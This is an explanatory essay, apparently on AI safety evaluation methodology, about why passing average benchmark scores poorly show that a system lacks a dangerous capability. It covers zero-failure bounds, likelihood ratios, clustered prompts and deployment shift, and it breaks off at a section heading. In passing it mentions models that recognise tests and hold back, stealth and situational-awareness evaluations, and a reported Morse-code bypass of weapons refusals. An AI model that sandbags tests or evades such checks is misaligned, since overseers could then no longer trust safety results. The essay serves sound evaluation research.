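# Average Benchmark Scores as Evidence That an AI System Lacks a Dangerous Capability

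## What a passing average says and what it leaves out

Most of the tests that AI companies run on their systems before release produce an aggregate score, which is a single number, usually an average, that summarises a system's results over all items of a test. When the score meets the threshold for safety, developers and regulators often infer that the system cannot or will not do something dangerous. This inference can fail because very different systems can earn the same average. One system may carry a small risk on every request, while another may be safe for nearly everyone but unsafe every time for a handful of users, or in one language, or on one topic.

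The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which write text in reply to an input (the prompt), and agents, which companies build by giving these models tools such as a web browser or a command line.

### From test items to a single score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks and count how many it solves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the practice as structured tests in a given domain followed by analysis of the results. Companies and governments base their release decisions partly on such tests, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to shape.

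A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of items. In a safety benchmark, the items are prompts that invite bad behaviour, typically harmful requests that the system should refuse. A failure here is an output that shows the bad behaviour.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which compares five safety benchmarks on 26 small language models, uses a common scoring method. An automated judge gives each reply 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system's score is the mean, with higher meaning safer. Different sets of replies can therefore get the same score. On 1,000 prompts, a system with ten outright failures and 990 perfect replies scores 0.99, as does one with twenty borderline replies and 980 perfect ones. The score is also the same whether the ten failures are spread across the test or all concern one topic.

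The mean also depends on decisions that have little to do with the system. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that any average over kinds of item fixes how much each kind of error counts and assumes a certain share of unsafe requests. A test made mostly of harmless requests therefore favours a permissive system over a cautious one, and a test made mostly of harmful requests does the reverse. For 8 of the 13 models in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), changing the scoring method moved the estimated rate of unsafe replies more than changing the set of prompts did, so 99% under one scoring method need not measure the same thing as 99% under another.

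Capability scores have a similar weakness. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) give the example of a biology test that draws most of its questions from one branch of the subject, so a model that is good only at that branch will seem good at biology as a whole. They measured how evenly 36 models' performance was spread across the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed some of the questions that resembled one another. Scores barely changed on the even benchmarks, but often changed by more than chance would explain on the uneven ones, which included a benchmark of medical research questions.

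Developers use a threshold to turn a score into a claim that a capability is absent. A developer names in advance a level of capability that would call for stronger safeguards, runs its tests, and reports whether the system has reached that level. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, records that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 challenges on stealth (acting without an overseer noticing) and 2 of 11 on situational awareness (working out its own circumstances). The model had reached none of Google's critical levels, and the report concludes that it is "therefore unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". Newer documents use much the same reasoning. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 states that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

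In 2026 OpenAI wrote that early results for Astra, then an unreleased model, were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. "Cannot rule out" is arguably the more exact wording, because it implies that the absence of a capability has to be shown.

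### Two systems with the same average

A clean test result is one with no failures, or too few to cross the threshold for concern. Two imaginary systems tested on the same safety benchmark show how little such a result can establish.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply on one try and an unsafe reply on another. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore treats each reply as one sample from a distribution, so a prompt that looks harmless after a few tries may still have some chance of failing. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that the system fails when it answers a given prompt once.

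System A has a 0.2% probability of failing on each prompt. System B always fails on 0.2% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both systems have an average pass rate of 99.8%.

If evaluators draw 500 prompts at random and ask each once, System A has a 0.998 chance of passing each prompt and about a 37% chance (0.998^500) of passing all of them. System B's result depends on which prompts are drawn rather than on chance in its replies, but it also has about a 37% chance of passing all 500, because each draw has a 0.998 chance of missing the bad prompts. More prompts would narrow the confidence bounds on the average, but no number of prompts will distinguish A from B if evaluators ask each one once and only count failures.

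Suppose that System B's bad prompts are the ones in a particular, little-used language. These prompts form a subpopulation, a part of all possible inputs that share a feature such as a language, topic, kind of user or context. Someone who sends System B twenty prompts in that language gets twenty failures, while the same person using System A has about a 4% chance of seeing even one. Everyone else gets no failures from System B, which is why its average is so high. Evaluators could instead report the worst-group score, which is the score on the subpopulation where the system does worst. System A would still get 99.8%, and System B would get zero.

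System B is exaggerated, but it resembles a reported case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for making weapons when the request came in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system was released.

Running each prompt ten times distinguishes the two systems. System A gives ten safe replies to a prompt with probability 0.998 to the tenth power, about 98%, so about 2% of prompts fail at least once. For System B the share stays at 0.2%, because each prompt either always fails or never does. In a test of 500 prompts, that means roughly ten failing prompts for System A and one for System B. A failing prompt will nearly always fail only once in ten tries on System A, but all ten times on System B.

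Repeating the prompts exposes System A's failures but does almost nothing to expose System B's. Over the 5,000 replies, the chance of seeing no failure falls below 1 in 20,000 for System A but remains 37% for System B, because asking a safe prompt nine more times reveals nothing about a prompt that triggers failure but that the evaluators never drew. Finding System B's failures takes different prompts, preferably of the kind that trigger them.

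Published tests often do little of either. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used three replies per prompt to imitate ordinary benchmark practice. Every model's mean score was between about 0.77 and 0.99, and several models had no failures on most prompts.

All of this assumed that the test prompts came from the same pool as real users' prompts. The target population is the set of inputs that a claim covers, such as everything users will send after release. If the benchmark is entirely in English, System B scores 100% on it no matter how many prompts it contains. If the product then becomes popular where the neglected language is common, so that one prompt in twenty is in that language, System B's failure rate rises to 5% while System A's stays at 0.2%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett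 and Thiergart, 2024) makes the corresponding point about capabilities. A system that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but the rate may not hold for real-world tasks, which aren't drawn from it.

Statisticians would call System B's bad prompts a tail, meaning the rare inputs or outputs with the highest risk. An average weights each input by how common it is, not by how much damage a failure on that input would do.

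### Three claims in one phrase

"The system lacks it" can express at least three claims, and the evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

The strongest claim is inability, meaning that the system cannot do the thing under any elicitation. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or training to bring out what a system can do. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reports that developers had so far mostly justified calling their models safe by citing inability. It defines an inability argument as the claim that the system lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe in any plausible deployment. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that the claim must hold even if the model were motivated to do the thing and nothing prevented it.

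No average can establish that claim. A single failure refutes it, so it is false of both System A and System B, yet each has a 37% chance of showing no failures on 500 prompts. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point that a solved task proves the system can do at least that much, while an unsolved one may mean only that the evaluators had not found the right tools or training. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a section of an AI safety textbook, describes the same asymmetry between proving that a capability is present and proving that it is absent.

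A passing average can support the more modest claim that the system seldom shows the behavior on a stated population of inputs. This holds only if the test prompts are a fair sample of that population, the system runs as it will in use, and the judge scores the outputs correctly. "System B fails on fewer than one prompt in 400" is true, but it does not give the failure rate for any particular user.

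The remaining claim is that the system will not perform the dangerous task once people are using it. A low failure rate is not enough to support this, because heavy use can still produce many failures. If users send a million prompts a day from the tested population, System A and System B each produce about 2,000 failures a day. People also don't choose prompts at random. An attacker needs about 500 attempts, on average, to get one failure from System A. With System B, an attacker who has found one bad prompt can get a failure every time they use it, and can share it with others.

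The claim about use also depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do when its abilities are drawn out well, and propensity, which is what it tends to do in use. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the two need different mathematics because more capability never hurts performance on a task, whereas a tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong. They also criticise existing propensity tests for reducing behaviour to a single figure that depends on the mix of situations in the test.

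*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, shows how much the situation can matter. Two OpenAI models of that year showed harmful tendencies in 2.2% and 7.8% of standard tests, but under pressure, rates among such low-scoring models reached as much as 59.3%. New incidents can also change a judgement about use. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents that had come to light in cybersecurity testing.

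Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment. These findings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the reviewers gave no probabilities because they considered the inputs too subjective.

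*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a system has a hidden dangerous capability. A system with a clean result could still be safe in the untested cases too, and perhaps that is the most likely possibility.

### Safety tests and capability tests as mirror images

Solving a task on a dangerous-capability evaluation counts against safety, so a low score is reassuring and the concern is the small set of tasks the system solved. These tasks correspond to the small set of failures that cause concern on a safety benchmark, where a high score is reassuring.

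Suppose System A has a 0.2% chance of solving any hacking task, while System B always solves the same 0.2% of tasks and never solves the others. Both average 0.2%, which most readers would round to "can't do it". But System B has a reliable skill, and a criminal who needs only that skill doesn't care that it fails the other tasks. Capability tests also tend to be short, because good tasks are expensive to make. On a test of 16 tasks, as many as the stealth and situational-awareness challenges had in total, each system would solve nothing about 97% of the time.

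One remedy is to set the standard for each task instead of for the average. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests, as an example, 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% on each task in the set. System B would fail that standard if the set included any task it can solve.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes two ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous capability before adding safeguards, or that it reliably refuses afterwards. At the time, Anthropic mainly took the first approach and Google stressed the second. The paper recommends reporting both, and *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives a reason. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, so testing only its knowledge overstates the risk. Testing only refusal understates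 the risk, since a model may refuse most requests and give usable help on the few it answers.

Passing averages on both a capability test and a refusal test don't show whether the harmful requests a system can carry out are the same ones it fails to refuse. Suppose a system can carry out 0.2% of harmful requests and fails to refuse 0.2% of them. If the two groups are independent, the system both can and will help with about four harmful requests in a million. If they are the same group, it can and will help with 2,000 in a million, with the same two averages.

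## Statistical theory: what a clean sample can rule out

A clean result on a random sample does limit how high a system's average failure rate can be, and the limit takes only a line of algebra. Suppose evaluators draw n prompts independently from the target population, run each one once and see no failures. If the system fails at an average rate p across that population, each draw passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians discard every value of p that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

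p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This shortcut is called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 520 prompts, the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

This is a 95% confidence bound, which means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, evaluators would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. A system with a clean result does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

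Medicine has used the rule for decades. A drug that harms nobody in a trial of 1,500 people could still harm one person in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, describes the rule as the way to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials. It adds that the rule also works within subgroups, such as one sex or age band, where n is the number of people in the subgroup.

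The bound on the average failure rate holds even when risk is uneven across prompts. When evaluators pick a prompt at random, the chance of a failure equals the average failure rate of the whole population, whether the risk is spread across all prompts or concentrated in a few. This is why the imaginary Systems A and B were equally likely to pass all 500 prompts. If evaluators instead take equal numbers of prompts from equally common groups, uneven risk between the groups makes a clean result less likely for a given average, so the bound is slightly more cautious than it needs to be.

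### From the average to each group

A bound on the average constrains the failure rate of any one subpopulation much less. A group that makes up 5% of the target population could fail 11% of the time and add only 0.55 percentage points to the average. A group that makes up less than 0.57% of the population could fail every time without pushing the average above the bound. System B's neglected language, at 0.2% of the population, is such a group.

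Looking at each group separately helps, but it leaves few prompts per group. Suppose the 520 prompts are divided equally among 20 languages, with 26 in each, and none produces a failure. For any one language, the formula with n = 26 gives a bound of 10.9%, about 19 times the bound on the average.

If evaluators publish a bound for each of the 20 languages and want all the bounds to hold at once, each bound needs a smaller error rate. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of bounds, which leaves 0.25% for each. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, recommends the exact zero-event formula over the rule of three partly because the exact formula allows other confidence levels. Using 0.0025 instead of 0.05 in that formula raises the bound for each language to 20.6%.

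The correction guards against groups that show no failures by luck. If the system's true failure rate were 10.9% in every language, each language would have a 5% chance of showing no failures, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 did. A developer who singled out that language and quoted the 10.9% bound for it would be wrong. If all 20 languages show no failures and the developer makes a claim only about the worst one, the 10.9% bound is defensible without the correction, because the system also had to pass all 26 prompts in that language. With or without the correction, the bound is far too high to reassure anyone about severe harm.

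Bounding each language's failure rate at 0.57%, the same bound as for the average, would take 520 prompts per language, or 10,400 in all. With the correction, it would take 1,040 per language, or 20,800 in all. Evaluators could avoid the extra prompts by assuming that the languages behave alike and pooling them, but a clean result barely tests that assumption, because a language that failed 2% of the time would still pass all 26 of its prompts about 59% of the time. Splitting a test also creates more chances for a false alarm, which is a separate problem from missing a real failure.

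### How far a clean result should move belief

A bound gives the range of failure rates that remain plausible, but someone deciding whether to release a system may also want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out by comparing the hypothesis that the system fails at some worrying rate p with the hypothesis that it fails at an acceptable rate. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half of p because 50% is the reduction that safety reports most often claim.

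The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

A person's odds on the worrying hypothesis after the test should equal their odds before it, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for safety.

For the same 520 prompts, the ratio is about 0.07 if the worrying rate is 1%, so someone who started at even odds should now give the worrying hypothesis a probability of about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should move only from 50% to about 44%, because a failure that rare was unlikely to show up in 520 prompts anyway.

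Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts needed for a ratio as small as some chosen threshold t:

n ≈ −ln(t) / (p/2)

The required number of prompts grows in proportion to 1/p. Kaur's two theorems restate this formula for failure rates above and below a boundary. Once evaluators have fixed the threshold, t, and the largest number of prompts they can run, N, the boundary is about −ln(t) / (N/2). Above it, some number of prompts within that limit is enough for a clean result to meet the threshold. Below it, no number within the limit is enough, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 prompts and a threshold that requires only that the odds halve, the boundary is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts.

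A regulator can set the threshold according to the stakes. If it thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, a clean result has to cut those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a worrying rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur also tabulates the probability that a system with a given true failure rate produces no failures, a probability the paper calls false certification. The table below lists some of those figures alongside the number of prompts that each standard of evidence requires.

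| True or worrying failure rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 2,100 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
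| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The 59.4% is the chance that a system with a failure rate of one in a thousand prompts gets through 520 of them without a failure, not the chance that a system which got through is unsafe.

The first row of the table is good news, and Kaur gives it as much weight as the others. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe system would show a given kind of failure about 1% of the time, a clean result on AdvBench supports a tenfold shift towards safety. A laboratory can work this out before running the test, while it can still change the design. Kaur calls it an overcorrection to view safety benchmarks as close to worthless, and that seems right given this arithmetic.

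For the very rare failures in the lower rows, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because the true rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

Kaur finds that, on 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the worrying rate is above about 0.13%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a single failure can count in the system's favour. At a worrying rate of 1%, evaluators would expect about five failures, compared with two or three at the acceptable rate, so seeing only one favours the system. Kaur notes that this happens at any worrying rate above about 0.27%. The worrying rate must therefore be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to count against the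 system and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

### Eight test suites against the boundary

Kaur then checked eight published test suites against these standards. If the failure rate of concern is 1%, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs at least 2,995 prompts, and none has that many. The largest has 2,100.

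The suites are worse at comparing two systems. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Kaur simulated a comparison between one system that fails 1% of the time and another that fails half as often. Power was 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench and 59.3% for the 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. Reaching the usual 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each system. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

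These figures, including "seven of eight", depend only on how many items each suite contains, because Kaur assumed the same failure rates for all eight. But the suites measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that test whether a system refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither could give a clean result in the sense that matters for AdvBench.

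The theorems assume that the prompts are approximately independent draws and that the scoring rule is fixed. A stricter judge that also flags borderline replies would raise the measured rate and could move a category of harm back above the boundary. The number of prompts needed also depends on the hypotheses. If the acceptable system were one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, about half as many prompts would be enough. The likelihood ratio depends only on the average failure rate, so Systems A and B get the same ratio from the same clean result.

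### Discrimination and positive controls

Red-teaming means trying to provoke failures, often by adapting each attempt to the last reply. Evaluators commonly summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper, argues that these rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because they compare unlike things or come from measurements of low validity. Kaur's framework gives another reason to doubt that they measure how much a test can prove.

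The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how differently the procedure performs on unsafe and safe systems. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new system, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so one campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that if the worrying failure rate were 0.1% per prompt.

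If the campaign also succeeds against 90% of acceptable systems, the ratio becomes 0.1/0.1, or 1, and an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence, even though the success rate against unsafe systems is still 90%. If the rates are 90% for unsafe systems and 85% for acceptable ones, five separate unsuccessful campaigns together provide slightly less evidence than one unsuccessful campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the formula, and they are not measurements of real procedures.

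A trial here is a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting each probe as a trial.

To learn how often a procedure catches an unsafe system, evaluators need to run it on a positive control, which is a system known to have the capability. Without that detection rate, a clean result could mean either that the capability is absent or that the procedure can't detect it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

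According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable controls but almost never publish the detection rate. The control also has to resemble the system under test. A model that recognises a test and holds back will be harder to catch than a control that does not, so the measured rate will overstate how well the procedure detects such a model. The false-positive rate is harder to measure because it requires systems that evaluators already know to be acceptable. Evaluators can assume a pessimistic value instead, but this may understate how much evidence a clean result provides.

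Even with positive controls, a clean result is weak evidence that no elicitation method would reveal the capability. Kaur calculates that a clean result barely changes the odds of that claim, whereas a reproducible failure changes them about a hundredfold if the procedure gives false positives 1% of the time.

### Testing for absence directly

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. For a dangerous capability, this would make absence the default. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) reverses the test. Evaluators choose a threshold rate and assume that the system solves the dangerous task at least that often. They may declare the capability absent, meaning that the system succeeds less often than the threshold, only if the results would have been very unlikely under that assumption.

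When the system solves no trials, the test is the same as the zero-failure bound, and ruling out a solve rate of 1% or higher at the 5% significance level takes 299 trials. It takes 473 trials if the system solves one and 628 if it solves two. A test with 16 trials and no solves can rule out only rates above 17%.

A short test can also fail a system whose true solve rate is well below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, the system has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a solve, so about a quarter of the time the evaluators could not declare the capability absent. If they instead plan for 628 trials and allow up to two solves, the system's chance of passing rises to 97%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves for choosing these numbers. When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations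 reporting a capability as absent had too little power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The capability may well have been absent in those cases, but the tests were too small to show it.

Testing in sequence can save trials. In the sequential probability ratio test, evaluators update a likelihood ratio after each trial and stop when it crosses a limit set in advance. To tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, they multiply the ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each unsolved trial and divide it by ten after each solve. If they declare the capability absent when the ratio reaches 20, they need about 330 unsolved trials in a row, and every solve adds roughly 250 more. A system whose true rate is 0.1% would finish in about 330 trials some 72% of the time, while the fixed test takes 628. For systems that lack the capability, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi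 report that their sequential version saves up to 40% of the trials on average, without weakening its guarantees.

Other comparisons can show larger savings. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on certifying the reliability of AI agents, reports that distinguishing 85% reliability from 95% takes roughly 58 sessions with the sequential test and 184 with a fixed sample. Part of that gap comes from the fixed-sample formula, which is deliberately cautious and works for any bounded measurement.

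The saving depends on choosing the stopping rule beforehand. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that neither kind of test keeps its guarantee if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. Random results fluctuate, so someone who checks an ordinary test after every observation will eventually see a "significant" result if they wait long enough, even when there is no real effect.

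*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that remain valid whatever cases the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, case by case, that the system will do badly on whichever group the auditor chooses next. If the system meets the standard in every group above a stated minimum size, no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is then at most 5%, so an auditor who reaches 20 has good evidence that the system fails in some group. Some of the paper's audits reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

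Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will eventually settle on a failing group. Rejecting it shows that this particular strategy will not settle on one. That certifies the whole system only if the strategy is certain to settle on a failing group, given enough time, whenever one exists. A weak auditor's failure to find anything therefore proves little, and the guarantee does not cover groups below the minimum size.

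Testing several capabilities raises the same problem as the 20 languages. If a system has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of wrongly ruling out at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. Bonferroni's raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 528 for ten capabilities and a 1% threshold. Simes's is less strict when several of the results are strong.

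### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these calculations count each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But benchmarks often consist of a few dozen templates filled in many ways, or include ten paraphrases of the same prompt. A system that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too, so the tenth version adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

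design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and ρ (the intra-cluster correlation) runs from 0, when prompts in a cluster are no more alike than any others, to 1, when they always give the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur's example has clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4. With that design effect, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound from a clean result rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. If the 520 prompts came from 20 templates and every version of a template gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 20 and the bound 13.9%. Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into the formula is only a first approximation, and recommends modeling the correlation directly for published bounds.

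Real benchmarks vary widely in this respect. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that generates questions on industrial maintenance from a set of rules, has about 45 questions per rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the whole benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions. The margin of error on a score of 75% grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

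*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing many 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The ordinary 95% confidence interval was about equally wide in both cases, but with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

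On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, tasks from the same project were much less alike, with a typical correlation of 0.037. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction to every test. They also can't always estimate the correlation from the test itself, because a test drawn from one or two sources contains almost no information about how sources differ. Qiu instead estimates it from earlier results, which worked well when systems answered each problem once and less well when they had 16 attempts.

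#### What counts as one trial

Asking the same prompt several times is an extreme form of clustering. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, for estimating an average score, any number of answers to one prompt is worth at most 1/ρ independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between those answers. If ρ is 0.5, five answers are worth about 1.7 observations and a thousand are worth just under two. More prompts would therefore be a better use of the money when estimating an average.

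Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how this can make a published result ambiguous. As Kaur recounts, Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is about 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled and scored five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful.

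If one bad reply was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could contain 4 to 20 bad replies, for a failure rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per reply. According to the card, about half of the replies to one of these prompts were affected, which suggests strong correlation within prompts. A claim about what users will experience requires the rate per reply, because users receive individual replies. Kaur found that almost no company reports the figures needed to calculate that rate.

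### From the test to real use

The zero-failure bound applies to the population the test prompts came from. Extending it to another population requires a linking assumption, a stated reason to think that results on the test inputs limit how the system will behave on the inputs it receives in use.

Without such an assumption, the test places no bound on failures in real use. Kaur proves this with an extreme version of System B and the English-only test, in which the prompts that always fail are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all prompts after release.

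Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the everyday example of a self-driving car. Its test data contain very little snow, and its owner lives somewhere that is nearly always snowy. Srivastava proves that, if safe and unsafe systems behave identically outside the rare condition, no way of analysing the test results can avoid large errors. The average error, for at least one possible system, is at least

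(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

where ε is the share of test cases with the condition, δ its share in real use, L the difference in failure rate that the condition makes, and m the number of test cases. Suppose snow appears in one test drive in 10,000 and on every real trip, and the unsafe car always fails in it. After 520 test drives the formula gives about 0.24, so whatever method evaluators use, there is some car whose failure rate they will misjudge by an average of at least 24 percentage points. This is a worst case, and a real car that handles snow badly might well show signs of trouble in heavy rain. Expecting such signs is already a linking assumption.

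A more exact linking assumption limits how much the mix of inputs can change between testing and use. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test population, and the system responds to a given prompt the same way in both. Then the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate on the test population, and a clean result on 520 random test prompts bounds the failure rate in use at 5.7%. An English-only test doesn't meet this condition if the system is used in other languages, because prompts in those languages were absent from the test population.

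Some evidence suggests a wide gap between tests and use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real first messages from people using chatbots. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They may be closer to what attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

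A list of test questions and answers cannot, alone, exclude two hypothetical systems. The first is a look-up table that stores an answer to every question on a biological-weapons test and nothing else. It would pass the test and appear to have a dangerous capability, yet it could not answer a single new question. The second is a capable system that recognises every test question and passes it to a harmless component, which answers as an incapable model would. Its results would be clean, although it still had the capability. Neither system is realistic, but people who exclude them are relying on beliefs about how models generalise from one input to another.

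Random sampling answers part of this argument. If evaluators draw fresh prompts from the target population after the developer has finished the system, nobody can have stored the answers to those prompts in advance. The zero-failure bound then holds however the system works inside, even if it is a look-up table. Fresh prompts do not help if the system can recognise a test by something other than the prompt, such as the software around it or the absence of a real user. Those cues are also part of the input, so a test that always contains them samples from a different population.

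## Capability tests and human trials

Evaluators can test for a dangerous capability by giving tasks to the system, or by giving tasks to people and letting some of them use the system. The result is usually an average, either the share of tasks the system solves or the difference in success rate between people with and without its help. Evaluators then treat a low value as evidence that the capability is absent.

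### How a suite of tasks becomes an average

A suite is a collection of tasks, which evaluators usually group into families. A cyber suite may have one family for finding flaws in software, another for breaking into networks and another for hiding from monitoring tools. In biology suites, models plan experiments or work out why one failed. In autonomy suites, models must complete long projects, such as AI research, without help. Evaluators run each task one or more times, divide the number of successes by the number of attempts, and average these rates over all tasks.

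Companies already assess the broadest families of tasks separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has different sections for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so a poor result in biology can't lower the hacking score. Within each domain, though, an average can still hide a dangerous capability. If a cybersecurity suite has ten equally weighted families, a model that solves every task in one family and none in the others averages 10%.

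Whether 10% is reassuring depends on what an attacker lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the resources for an attack to a ladder leading to a gate, the point where the harm becomes feasible. Attackers already have some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and AI may add others. A criminal gang that has malware and a way to collect ransoms, but can't get into its victims' networks, needs AI's help only with the family of tasks about getting in, while a beginner with none of the rungs may need help with all ten families.

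### One success in many attempts

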